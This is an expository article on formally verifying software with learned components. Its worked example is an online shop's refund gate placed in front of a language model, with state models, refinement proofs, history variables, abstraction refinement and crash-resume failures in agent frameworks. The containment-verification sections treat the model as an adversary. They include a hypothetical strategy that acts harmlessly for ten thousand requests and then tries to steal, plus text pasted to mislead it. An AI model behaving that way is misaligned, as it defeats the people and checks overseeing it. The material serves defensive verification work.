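# Formal verification of systems with learned components: state models, refinement, and assumptions about observation and authority

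## What a proof about a system with a learned part says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system allows. Chip designers routinely use it, and software engineers have applied it to device drivers, compilers and at least one operating-system kernel. More recently, researchers have turned to systems with a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training, such as the vision network of a self-driving car or a language model that can send e-mail or move money.

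Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that tests can find bugs but cannot show that none remain, because each test covers one input and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. He concluded that correctness should be proved from the program's text alone, which is finite and governs every run. This is hard to do for a learned component such as a language model, because its "text" is a list of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with the next message.

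### An assistant that can refund orders

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers. The model reads a complaint, looks up the order and, if the complaint seems justified, calls a payment tool to issue a refund. The call passes through a gate, ordinary code that can refuse it, before reaching the payment service. The owner wants a guarantee that the shop never refunds the same order twice.

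This can go wrong in many ways. A customer might ask again the next day, when the assistant has no memory of the earlier conversation. Someone might paste in text written to mislead the model. Or the payment might go through but the confirmation never arrive, so the software tries again. A test suite might contain a few of these cases, but a proof has to cover all of them, including those nobody thought of, so it needs an exact account of what can happen.

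### States, steps and properties

That account is usually a state machine, consisting of a set of states, an initial state and the permitted steps between states. A state is a snapshot of everything the model represents, and a run is a sequence of states, each reached from the previous one by a permitted step. Several steps may be possible from the same state (a customer writes, the assistant requests a refund, or a payment times out), and a proof has to hold whichever comes next.

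A specification states precisely what the system may and may not do. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, treat it as a set of permitted behaviours, where a behaviour is a run and only its externally visible part counts. A state machine can also generate this set, and it is usually much simpler than the real system. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, recalls realising that correctness itself can be expressed as a second, more abstract program, which the first has to implement. For the shop, the abstract program could have just one kind of step, which refunds an order that it has not refunded before. It would contain no customers, messages or networks.

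Properties of runs come in two basic kinds, for which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions. A safety property rules out some bad event. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable point by which the damage is done, and nothing later can repair it. Write $\sigma$ for an infinite run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property when, for every $\sigma$,

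$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

The double refund fits this definition because the violation is complete at the second payment. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer entitled to a refund receives one. No finite run can violate such a property, because however long a customer has waited, the refund may still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also pointed out that proving safety requires an invariant, while proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, typically about some quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink forever.

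An invariant is a condition that holds in the initial state and that every step preserves. By induction, it then holds in every state that any run can reach, so a short argument can cover infinitely many runs. The desired property alone often fails this test, because a step could break it from a state that no run reaches. The prover then has to find a stronger condition that every step preserves. For the shop, the stronger condition might add that the gate's record lists every order already paid.

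### Refinement and where it came from

Real code has database rows, time-outs and half-finished transactions that the specification leaves out. Refinement relates the code to the specification. A concrete system refines an abstract model if the model permits every visible behaviour of the system. If the model never pays out twice on an order, then neither does any system that refines it, as long as payments are visible events.

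Whole runs are awkward to compare because they may be infinite, so the usual proof works one step at a time. In Abadi and Lamport's example, the specification describes a queue as a sequence of waiting elements, and the implementation stores them in an array. The prover defines a function that maps each state of the array to the queue it represents, then checks that every step of the array program either matches a step of the abstract queue or leaves that queue unchanged. Such a function is called a refinement mapping. A simulation relation serves the same purpose but allows one concrete state to correspond to several abstract ones.

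Sometimes no mapping exists even though the implementation is correct, for instance because the specification includes history that the code doesn't need to store. The remedy is to add auxiliary variables that record the past or anticipate later choices to the model of the code, without changing its visible behaviour. Abadi and Lamport proved that, for safety specifications in a suitable form, adding such variables to a correct implementation always makes a mapping possible.

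Refinement began as advice to programmers. Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth (*Program Development by Stepwise Refinement*, reprinted in 1978) recommended building a program through a series of increasingly detailed versions. In practice the steps were often too large to judge by intuition, so Ralph-Johan Back developed a formal system for proving them correct in his Helsinki thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), revised as *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980). This was the beginning of the refinement calculus. Back's refinement relation is transitive, so if each version correctly refines the one before, the final program correctly refines the initial specification. Simulation originated separately in two handwritten memos by Robin Milner from 1970 and 1971, followed by his *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971). Milner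 had noticed that programmers store data in efficient but unnatural forms while still thinking in the natural ones, and wrote of the real program simulating "the ideal program that never got written". His proof technique was to list the pairs of related states and check each pair separately. Kuper (2025), in *where simulation came from*, sees the same idea as central to industrial refinement proofs such as that of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel.

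### Model checkers, program verifiers and proof assistants

A model checker searches the reachable states of a model automatically, and when the property fails it returns a run that breaks it. Users of SPIN and NuSMV, two well-known model checkers, state properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the example $\mathbf{G}(\neg auth \Rightarrow \neg access)$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "in every state". The formula means that the agent may never touch the data while it is unauthenticated. Model checking scales poorly because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of an agent's plan. The verified agent systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

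Program verifiers such as Dafny work on source code. The programmer states what must hold before and after each procedure and throughout each loop, and the tool turns these annotations into formulas for an automatic solver. With a proof assistant such as Coq, the user supplies the argument, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every inference is valid.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the writer can be a language model. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent proposes a proof and the surrounding software submits it to Coq. If Coq rejects the proof, the agent receives the failing step, the error message and the open goal, and tries again until Coq accepts a proof or the retry budget runs out. This check removes the need to trust the agent, but someone still has to choose the right theorem. Dantas and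 colleagues warn that a sound checker gives false assurance if the formula it checks misstates the requirement.

### Assumptions, system, property

Whatever the tool, the result is that system S has property P under assumptions A. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes this as $E, M \models P$, where $M$ is the model under study, $E$ states the assumptions about its environment and $\models$ means "satisfies". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the verifier as a procedure that takes a system, an environment and a property and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the result is no.

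A recent theorem about language-model agents shows how much a proof can depend on its assumptions, A. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate that passes each operation an agent proposes to a logical solver, and proves that no run reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction along the run and treats the language model as an adversary. If the run has been safe so far and the solver finds the next operation consistent with the rules, the next state is also safe, regardless of why the model proposed the operation. The proof assumes, among other things, that nobody can alter the trusted code and that the translation from natural language into formal terms is faithful. The paper concedes that such translation is still an active research problem. The theorem is valid, but it may not apply to a deployed system if the deployer cannot vouch for the translation.

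A stronger assumption makes P easier to prove, but the proof then applies in fewer circumstances. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the assumption about the environment to be as weak as possible while still guaranteeing P. They also want the running system to monitor whether the assumption holds, and they accept that a designer may have to settle for a stronger one because it is easier to monitor.

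### Why the learned component enters as an unknown

A language model or a vision network would naturally belong inside S, with the rest of the software, but its size is one obstacle. According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible at their scale. The paper presents an exception, a verifier that explores a model's output distribution and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's response to a given prompt has some checkable property. These bounds are about the model itself, but each covers only one prompt, and a shop cannot list in advance every message its customers will write.

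The deeper obstacle is that there is no specification to verify the learned part against. Seshia and colleagues ask what a specification would look like for a module that has to tell humans from other objects, and call writing such specifications "hard, perhaps even impossible" where the task resembles a Turing test. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, reaches nearly the same conclusion about perception components. Both papers respond by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object can be written without mentioning neural networks. The refund property works the same way. It is easy to state in logic that an order must never be refunded twice, even though nobody can define a good reply to an angry customer that way.

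This leaves the learned component out of the model, and there are two common ways to fill the gap. One is an assumption about the component's output, for example that the network's distance estimate is never off by more than a metre in daylight. The other is an arbitrary-output model, which may return any value of the right type. Verification tools call this "havoc".

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the language model as an adversary that may issue any tool call the interface can express, and leaves its weights and training out of scope. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that the model can use, along with a list of the capabilities the skill declares, such as reading files or opening network connections. The property to be proved is that no run involves a capability missing from the list. The only structural assumption about the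 surrounding software is that it can intercept every call before the call takes effect. This makes the problem small enough for a computer to enumerate. With ten declared capabilities, one extra symbol for everything outside the list and at most eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences to examine, or about 210 million.

A proof of this kind still holds if the model is updated, receives a malicious prompt or makes foolish mistakes, because it never assumes that the model behaves well. However, Seshia and colleagues warn that an environment model for a self-driving car that admits too many behaviours is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. The same difficulty arises if a proof allows a vision network to report anything, because the network could then report an empty road where a child is standing, and safe driving could not be proved. The two cases differ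 in whether the surrounding software can check the output. The gate can compare an order number with its records, but the car often has no independent way to confirm that the road is clear, so a proof that relies on perception usually needs an assumption about what the network reports.

Assuming arbitrary output also doesn't help prove liveness, because an unconstrained assistant may do nothing. An assistant that turned down every customer would satisfy the double-refund property. Metere identifies the model's freedom to refuse to act as the one thing the three verification methods don't cover.

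### What the refund guarantee depends on

The shop's language model can therefore be modeled as a component that may output anything, and the proof has to rely on the gate and what surrounds it. The value of such a proof depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Which state must the model keep? Without some record of past payments, a second refund looks just like a first one, and nobody can even express the failure.
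2. Does the code follow the model? A proof about a state machine carries over to software only through refinement, and even then the compiler, the database and the hardware usually belong to the trusted base, the things that must be right although nobody has proved them so.
3. What can the software see? If the payment service goes quiet, a completed payment and a failed one may look identical to the gate, which still has to decide whether to try again.
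4. Who else can pay? An employee with a login at the payment provider can send a refund that never touches the gate. The assumption that every relevant effect passes through the checked interface goes by the name of complete mediation, and it is a claim about passwords and permissions as much as about code.

A fifth question, whether the customer deserved the refund, is of a different kind. A customer who lies about a broken lamp and is refunded exactly once has not violated the specification. The owner could add a variable called "deserved" to the state model and forbid refunds where it is false, but in this shop the language model would have to set that variable.

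## Choosing the state that makes a failure visible

A check cannot find a failure that its model has no way to represent. The failure-relevant state is the set of variables a model must include for a given failure to be expressible in it and reachable by one of its runs.

To find the variables that make a failure visible, a modeler can write the failure as a condition on a state and list the variables in that condition. The model also needs to include the steps that change those variables and whatever decides whether those steps happen.

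Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, makes the listing a formal part of designing an agent system. For every rule, the designer lists the parts of the state that the rule refers to, which Sterling calls its "state footprint". In one example, two agents share a budget of \$100,000. Agent A can spend \$45,000 and agent B can spend \$60,000, and each sees only its own local state. Either payment alone is within the budget, but together they come to \$105,000. The rule is about total spending, which neither agent's local state contains, so checking the agents one at a time would miss the failure. Sterling has both agents propose their payments to a component that sees the total and can refuse.

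### The double refund, step by step

For the online shop, the failure is that the payment service pays out more than once on the same order. This condition depends on one variable, *paid*, which is the number of payments made on the order. The failure is *paid* ≥ 2.

The most obvious model of the shop has only one variable per order, a yes-or-no *refunded*, and one step that changes it from no to yes. A second refund is impossible in this model. Adding *paid* doesn't help if the same step both pays the customer and records the payment, because the two variables then always change together. A model checker would confirm that *paid* never exceeds 1, even though the real shop could still pay twice.

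Real software pays and records at different moments. The gate looks up the order, calls the payment service and then writes the result to its database, and the server can crash anywhere in between. Whether a second payment follows depends on how far the gate had got and on what survives the crash. The model therefore needs two more variables:

- *row* is the database entry for the order, either "open" or "refunded". It survives a crash.
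- *phase* is the gate's position in its own program: "idle", "about to call" (it has found the row open but has not called the payment service) or "pending" (it has called but has not yet written the result). It exists only in memory, so a crash resets it to "idle".

The failure now takes five steps. To keep the model small, the payment happens at the moment of the call.

| Step | *row* | *phase* | *paid* |
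|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | open | idle | 0 |
| The assistant requests a refund and the gate finds the row open | open | about to call | 0 |
| The gate calls the payment service, which pays | open | pending | 1 |
| The server crashes and restarts | open | idle | 1 |
| The assistant requests the refund again and the gate finds the row open | open | about to call | 1 |
| The gate calls the payment service, which pays | open | pending | 2 |

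The language model does nothing strange in this run. It only repeats a request.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, produced the same failure in real agent software by killing a workflow at chosen moments. The workflow's effect outside its own state was to add an entry to a separate ledger. The ledger was correctly empty when Khan killed the workflow just before it added the entry. When he killed it just after, the ledger held one entry, and the resumed workflow added a second in every repetition.

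The gate can fix this by changing the row from "open" to "about to call" in a single database operation before it calls the payment service. Only the process that made this change may call the service, and only once. The invariant is that *paid* never exceeds 1, and that it is still 0 while the row is open or the process that claimed it has yet to call. Every step preserves this invariant, including a crash. However, a crash just before the call leaves the customer unpaid, and the shop's own data then look exactly as they would after a crash just after the payment. Deciding what to do next therefore requires information from the payment service.

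### Variables that only remember

The gate reads *row* and *phase* but not *paid*, which is in the model only so that the failure can be stated. A variable like *paid*, which records the past without affecting what happens next, is called a history variable.

*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives an exact rule for adding a history variable. TLA+ is Lamport's language for describing state machines as logical formulas, in which a prime marks a variable's value after a step. To add a history variable $h$, the designer gives it an initial value and adds the formula $h' = exp_A$ to each step $A$. The expression $exp_A$ may use the old and new values of the other variables and the old value of $h$, but the original parts of the step may not use $h$. With $h$ hidden, the specification allows exactly the original behaviours. In the shop, *paid* starts at 0, the call to the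 payment service has $paid' = paid + 1$, and every other step has $paid' = paid$. Adding *paid* therefore can't cause or prevent a double refund.

Lamport and Merz point out that history variables can also turn a requirement about order into an ordinary invariant. "The gate must check the row before it pays" is a requirement on a whole run, but if a variable records which actions have happened, the requirement becomes a condition on each state. The real software doesn't need to include this variable.

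History variables can also make a refinement mapping possible where none existed. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the specification contains a clock that counts upwards forever, and the system displays the clock's last binary digit. The implementation alternates between 0 and 1. Both produce the same output, but no function can recover the clock's value from the implementation's state, because a displayed 0 could stand for 0, 2, 4 or any other even number. Adding a history variable that counts the changes provides the clock's value.

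Recording the past in history variables isn't always enough to define a refinement mapping. Suppose the specification chooses ten arbitrary values before showing any of them, while the implementation chooses each value as it shows it. The mapping would need values that the implementation hasn't chosen yet. Jim Saxe found a simple example in which history variables failed, and Abadi and Lamport responded by introducing prophecy variables, which predict later choices.

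### Too little detail and too much

A model can be too coarse in two ways. It can leave out steps that the real system can take, so the checker misses failures that depend on them, as it did when the model combined paying and recording into one step. It can also merge different states while keeping every step that any of them allowed. The model then allows runs that the real system doesn't, so the checker can raise false alarms.

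Suppose someone simplifies the refund model by dropping *row*. The model then doesn't determine whether the gate would find the order open, so it has to allow a new refund whenever the gate is idle. The checker might report a run in which the gate pays, records the payment, receives another request and pays again. This reported failure is spurious, because in the detailed model the row is marked "refunded" after the first payment and the second request fails.

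Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues published in 2000, uses such false alarms to decide what detail to add. It begins with a coarse model that permits everything the detailed one does. If the property holds in the coarse model, it holds in the detailed one too. Otherwise the checker returns a failing run and tries to replay it in the detailed model. The failure is real if the replay succeeds, but if it gets stuck, the method separates the merged states responsible and checks again. For the shop, the replay gets stuck at the second request, so the method restores the distinction between an open and a refunded row. The next check returns the run with the crash, and this time the replay succeeds.

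Too much detail makes the check infeasible. The refund model has two values for *row*, three for *phase* and three for *paid* if counting stops at 2, so it has at most 18 states. A model of five orders has up to 18⁵ states, or about 1.9 million, and a model of ten has up to about 3.6 trillion. Since no order affects another and the same rule applies to all, the model can include only one. It can also leave out the complaint text, because the gate must prevent a double payment whatever the customer wrote.

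The number of states grows quickly in Khan's models. The main model in Khan's resume study has 59 distinct states with three tasks and one crash, and about 7.4 million with ten tasks, four crashes and more attempts to resume. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) examines agents that share memory. Its largest complete check, with two agents, one memory cell and three operations, covered 9.3 million states in 38 seconds. With three agents and six or nine operations, the checker explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

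A failure found in a small model also exists in larger ones, because the extra agents can stay idle. Finding no failure in a small model doesn't rule one out in larger models, since a failure might need more agents than the small model has. For the resume model, Khan therefore added a machine-checked proof that covers any number of tasks.

### Agents that share memory

The second study deals with agents acting on outdated data. Language models make this problem worse because they take seconds or minutes to generate a response, and other agents can change the shared data between an agent's read and its write. In Khan's example, a travel-booking agent reads the date 14 June and starts preparing a booking. While it is working, the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent still books 14 June, although no component has malfunctioned.

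A model in which reading and writing form a single step can't contain this failure. Khan's model records what each operation read and wrote, and when. Operation $i$ has the "stale generation" problem if an operation $j$ by a different agent writes to a memory cell $c$ that $i$ has read, such that

$$read\_time_i < write\_time_j < write\_time_i$$

and the value that $j$ wrote to $c$ differs from the one that $i$ read. If reading and writing were simultaneous, the first and last times would be equal and no other write could fall between them. With the times separate, TLC, the model checker for TLA+, finds a counterexample of only five states.

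Khan defines three more failures of this kind, and each requires different information.

| Failure | What happens | What the model has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent has since replaced | Values and times of reads and writes |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that disappeared after the agent chose it | The chosen tool, and the available tools before and after generation |
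| Causal cascade | A result survives although it relied on work that the system later cancelled | Which operations relied on which, and which ones the system cancelled |
| Tool-effect reordering | Effects occur in a different order from the one the agent issued | Both orders |

The causal cascade also shows how missing variables lead to false alarms. Khan's earlier drafts of the model did not record cancellations or dependencies, and defined the failure as reading a value that no surviving operation had written. That condition catches real cascades, but it also flags an agent that reads an initial value in a run where nothing went wrong. Adding fields for cancellations and dependencies removed the false alarms.

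The best evidence from deployed software concerns a simpler failure, the lost update. In May 2026 a user of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, reported that a to-do list was visible while the agent worked but disappeared when it finished. The application runs on LangGraph, a widely used framework for agent workflows, where each write to a shared variable replaces the previous value by default. A later step had written an empty value over the list. Khan reproduced the bug with two to-do items, which vanished without an error message but survived once the variable had a rule for merging new values with old ones.

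Khan then modelled the two kinds of variable in Verus, a program verifier for Rust. The proof shows that a variable that appends each contribution always contains its initial value followed by every contribution. A two-step example shows the default kind losing a contribution. The repair was harder in practice because deer-flow's merging rule conflicted with another component that declared the same list with a different type.

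Letta lets several agents edit one block of memory, and it lost updates in the same way. When Khan had four agents add to a shared plan at the same time over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns of this and recommends giving each agent its own section.

There is less evidence that stale generation itself occurs in deployed systems. LangGraph and Letta prevent it by refreshing the shared data when the agent generates, and Khan found no deployed framework that allows it. In Khan's experiments, the failure occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions depending on the task, but Khan designed the tasks to produce high or low rates, so these numbers don't indicate how common it is.

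### What "resume" means in five frameworks

Agent frameworks save their progress so that a run can continue after a crash or a pause for human approval. Khan studies what happens to completed work when a run resumes. He specifies six properties, including that no effect happens twice, that one approval permits one action and that the software never saves invalid data. The TLA+ model tracks a counter of effects for each task, the saved checkpoints, whether the run is waiting for a person and the software's decision after each crash. A reference design satisfies all six properties in the model. Khan then tested five real frameworks using scripted workflows without a language model, so that variation in model output wouldn't affect the results.

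Each framework behaved differently. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash but not after a pause for approval. LlamaIndex Workflows repeated the code before a pause in one of its two approval methods, as its documentation warns. AutoGen AgentChat repeated nothing when it restored a saved state, and it rejected a state that Khan had tampered with. pydantic-graph duplicated no work after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it couldn't resume.

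CrewAI promised in its documentation that restoring a checkpoint would not run completed work again. In Khan's test, the first step finished, the second failed, and the restored run repeated the first. The workflow's counter still ended at 11, the correct value, because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the beginning. Only a separate count of outside effects showed that the first step had run twice. If that step charges a card, the customer pays twice while every saved variable looks right. A specification written in terms of CrewAI's saved state would not be enough to detect the repeated step, just as *row* alone is not enough to detect the double refund.

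Khan's own model had a similar gap. It treated accepting a person's approval and clearing the "waiting" flag as a single step, so two processes in the model could never accept the same approval. In LangGraph, two processes that resumed the same paused run at once could both accept it, and the approved action happened twice in all ten repetitions. With sixteen processes, it happened sixteen times. Another process could accept the approval for about as long as the approved step took to run, which can be many seconds for a call to a language model.

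Khan represented this failure by adding a counter of accepted approvals and a second process that reads the flag before the first process clears it. TLC then found the violation in a model of 95 states. The separate counter matters because software can accept one approval twice and still perform the action only once. The effects are then right, but the record of who approved what is wrong. Permissions that earlier calls use up need a counter for the same reason.

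Khan's repair, like the one for the refund gate, requires a process to claim the approval in the shared database before it runs the approved step. An earlier version made the claim when the framework saved the approval, and it refused the slower process only after that process had acted. The repaired version makes the claim when the framework loads the saved state, and the action then happened once in each of ten repetitions. The test code was still private when the study came out, so outsiders couldn't yet rerun it.

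### States learned from recorded runs

Building these models takes expert work, and someone has to repeat it whenever the agent changes. An alternative is to learn the model from records of what the agent has done.

AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) learns a Markov decision process, a state machine in which the agent chooses an action and the next state follows with some probability. A developer defines the states by hand, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug" for an agent that repairs software. AgentGuard estimates the probabilities by counting how often each action leads from one state to another. A probabilistic model checker then uses the model to calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to succeed. Koohestani illustrates the method on a program-repair agent but doesn't measure how accurate its predictions are.

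Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, try to learn the states as well. Their software builds a decision tree from recorded variables, with questions such as whether the agent has written any files yet, and treats each leaf of the tree as a state. It prefers the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next. If $C(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ the number of times this led to state $s'$, the estimated probability is

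$$P(s,a,s') = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}.$$

The method was tested on 1,000 ordinary runs of a file-handling agent and 1,000 runs with deliberate anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms for the second kind. The paper attributes this to states that merge too much behaviour. Counterexample-guided refinement is planned as a way to separate them, but has not yet been implemented.

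The refinement planned for TriCEGAR gives a weaker guarantee than the classical method. It treats a counterexample as spurious if no recorded run supports it, even though the agent might still produce it later, whereas the classical method requires that the detailed system can't produce it. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss behaviour absent from the records.

TriCEGAR's method of choosing states is also a poor fit for failures like the double refund. After a crash, the assistant requests the refund again, whether or not the payment went through. The next tool is the same in both cases, so separating them would not improve the predictions of a tree built to predict tools, even though one case leads to a correct refund and the other to a double payment. If the records don't include the number of payments, the tree can't separate them. The learned probability of a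 double payment would then be an average over both cases, and it would change if crashes became more frequent, even if the agent behaved as before.

Which probability the checker computes also matters. TriCEGAR's prototype computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure over all the ways the agent might choose its tools. Both describe the best case. They can justify an alarm, since a high minimum probability of failure means the run is likely to fail whichever tools the agent chooses. A safety guarantee would need the maximum probability of failure.

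Rare failures are the hardest to learn. Suppose the server crashes between payment and database write once in every 100,000 refunds. A log of 10,000 refunds then has about a 90% chance of containing no such crash, and because TriCEGAR treats unobserved transitions as absent, the learned model would give the double refund a probability of zero. Even if refunds are independent, finding no failures in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 double payments in a million refunds. The hand-built 18-state model contains the failing run even if no server has ever crashed between the two steps.

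## Proving that the software obeys its model whatever the AI outputs

The repaired refund gate marks an order in the database before it calls the payment service. A model checker can confirm that this works by visiting every state of the small refund model. Most agent software has far too many states to visit because it stores file paths, messages and lists of past calls. A refinement proof avoids the search by comparing the software with a much simpler model one step at a time. If the simpler model can match every step the software takes, the software is safe on runs of any length, whatever the language model outputs.

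### Steps, actions and events

Moon and Varshney (2026) set out this method for AI agents in *Containment Verification*. They verify what they call the containment layer, the ordinary software between a language model and the outside world. In the online shop, the gate is the containment layer.

They describe the software as a labelled transition system, a state machine whose steps carry labels. It consists of

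$$\mathcal{T} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{E}, s^0, \rightarrow),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions the AI can output, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of boundary events, $s^0$ the initial state and $\rightarrow$ the permitted steps. A boundary event is an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a file read. The notation

$$s \xrightarrow[a]{e} s'$$

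means that if the AI outputs action $a$ in state $s$, the software may produce event $e$ and move to state $s'$. Several steps can be possible for the same state and action, for example because the server might crash.

There must be at least one step for every combination of state and action, so that the software always has a response, even if it only refuses. A refusal is a step whose event is "no effect". The distinction between actions and events matters because the AI controls only the action. It can request a second refund any number of times, and the proof has to show that the software never makes a second payment.

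### A language model that can output anything

In the arbitrary-output model, the AI may choose any action at any step. A run is then a sequence of states, actions and events,

$$s_0,\; a_0,\; e_0,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; e_1,\; s_2,\; \ldots,$$

that begins in the initial state and in which each $s_i \xrightarrow[a_i]{e_i} s_{i+1}$ is a permitted step. The set of all such runs is $\mathrm{Tr}^H(\mathcal{T})$, where $H$ stands for "havoc". The only condition on the action $a_i$ is that it belongs to $\mathcal{A}$. There are no prompts, weights or probabilities in the definition.

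This set covers every real model that outputs actions of the right type. Moon and Varshney represent a model's strategy as a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. For example, a strategy could return harmless actions for ten thousand requests and then return one that attempts to steal from the shop. A model that picks its words at random doesn't follow a fixed function, but each run still produces one sequence of actions, and the set includes every such sequence.

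### Refinement over boundary events

The proof compares an abstract model $M$ with an implementation $I$, both of which are labelled transition systems with the same actions. Each has a safety condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$, which can refer to the state before a step, the action, the event and the state after the step. For the shop, the condition is that a payment happens only if the order was unpaid before the step.

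The implementation refines the abstract model if some relation $\mathcal{R}$ between their states and some relation $\mathcal{Q}$ between their events meet three conditions.

1. **Initial states.** The two initial states are related: $(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$.
2. **Steps.** Whenever $(s_M, s_I) \in \mathcal{R}$ and the implementation can take a step $s_I \xrightarrow[a]{e_I} s_I'$, the abstract model can take a step $s_M \xrightarrow[a]{e_M} s_M'$ with the same action, such that $(s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}$ and $(e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$.
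3. **Safety.** For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$, then the implementation's step satisfies $\Pi_I$.

$\mathcal{R}$ is a simulation relation. The abstract model must be able to match every step the implementation takes, so the implementation may do less than the abstract model permits but never more.

Moon and Varshney prove that if $I$ refines $M$ and every step of every run in $\mathrm{Tr}^H(M)$ satisfies $\Pi_M$, then every step of every run of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$, whatever strategy the AI uses.

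The proof takes an arbitrary run of the implementation and builds an abstract run alongside it. The first condition guarantees that the initial states are related. If the two systems are in related states after $i$ steps and the implementation takes its next step with action $a_i$, the second condition provides an abstract step with the same action that leads to related states again. By induction, this continues for the whole run.

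The abstract run therefore contains exactly the actions that the AI chose. Since the arbitrary-output model allows every sequence of actions, this run belongs to $\mathrm{Tr}^H(M)$, and by the first premise each of its steps satisfies $\Pi_M$. The third condition then gives $\Pi_I$ for each step of the implementation. $\blacksquare$

The argument does not depend on the reason for an action. It applies to runs of any length, whereas Metere's enumeration covers runs of up to eight calls. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* also uses induction along a run with an adversarial language model, but for a single system, while refinement also connects a detailed system to a simple one.

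The abstract model and the two relations appear only in the proof. A badly chosen relation can make the proof fail, but it can't lead to a false conclusion about the implementation.

### The refund gate

In the repaired gate, an order's database row can be "open", "claimed" (the gate has recorded that it is about to call) or "refunded". The gate's phase is still "idle", "about to call" or "pending", and describes the process that claimed the order. As before, *paid* counts the order's payments.

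| Step | When it can happen | What changes | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The assistant requests a refund and the row is open | *row* becomes "claimed" and *phase* "about to call" | None |
| Refuse | The assistant requests a refund and the row is claimed or refunded | Nothing | None |
| Call | *phase* is "about to call" | *phase* becomes "pending" and *paid* goes up by 1 | Payment |
| Record | *phase* is "pending" | *row* becomes "refunded" and *phase* "idle" | None |
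| Crash | At any time | *phase* becomes "idle" | None |

The last three steps can happen whatever the assistant outputs, and the gate can always do nothing.

The abstract model is much smaller. Its only variable records whether the order is paid, and its only steps are paying an unpaid order and doing nothing. Its safety condition holds because no step pays an order that is already paid.

The relation $\mathcal{Q}$ matches payments with payments and "no effect" with "no effect". The relation $\mathcal{R}$ holds between an abstract state and a state of the gate if:

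- the abstract order is unpaid and *paid* = 0, or the abstract order is paid and *paid* = 1;
- whenever *row* is "open", *paid* = 0;
- whenever *phase* is "about to call", *paid* = 0 and *row* is "claimed".

Initially the row is open, the gate is idle and nobody has paid, so the initial states are related. We next check each step from an arbitrary pair of related states.

Before the request step, the row was open, so *paid* was 0. It is still 0 after the step, as the relation requires when the gate is about to call. The abstract model does nothing during this step.

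**Call.** When the gate is about to call, *paid* is 0 and the abstract order is unpaid, so the abstract model can make a payment too. Afterwards *paid* is 1 and the abstract order is paid. The relation also requires that the row not be open at this point, which holds because the row was claimed before the call and the call doesn't change it.

**Crash.** A crash erases the phase but leaves *row* and *paid* unchanged, so an open row still means an unpaid order. The gate is no longer about to call. The abstract model takes no step.

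In the remaining cases, recording the result sets the row to "refunded" and the phase to "idle", so the requirements for an open row and an imminent call no longer apply, and a refusal changes nothing. Safety carries over because the gate pays only when the abstract model also pays. The abstract model pays only unpaid orders, so *paid* is 0 and this is the order's first payment.

The language model appears only in the first two rows of the table. If it requests the same refund a thousand times, the gate accepts at most one request.

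The same proof fails for the original gate, which left the row open until it had a result to record. After the call, the row is still open but *paid* is 1, which the relation forbids. This is a real fault in the software, because a crash at this point leads to the double refund. The failed proof alone wouldn't establish that, since a different relation might work.

### Refunds that never arrive

After a crash, the gate may find an order that is claimed but not refunded, and its own data don't show whether *paid* is 0 or 1.

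Suppose a developer adds a blind retry, so that on restart the gate calls the payment service again for every claimed order. When *paid* is already 1, the gate enters the phase "about to call" with a paid order, which the relation excludes. Choosing another relation won't help, because the server can reach this state and the next call would bring *paid* to 2. The gate also can't retry only the unpaid orders, since it has no record of which ones they are.

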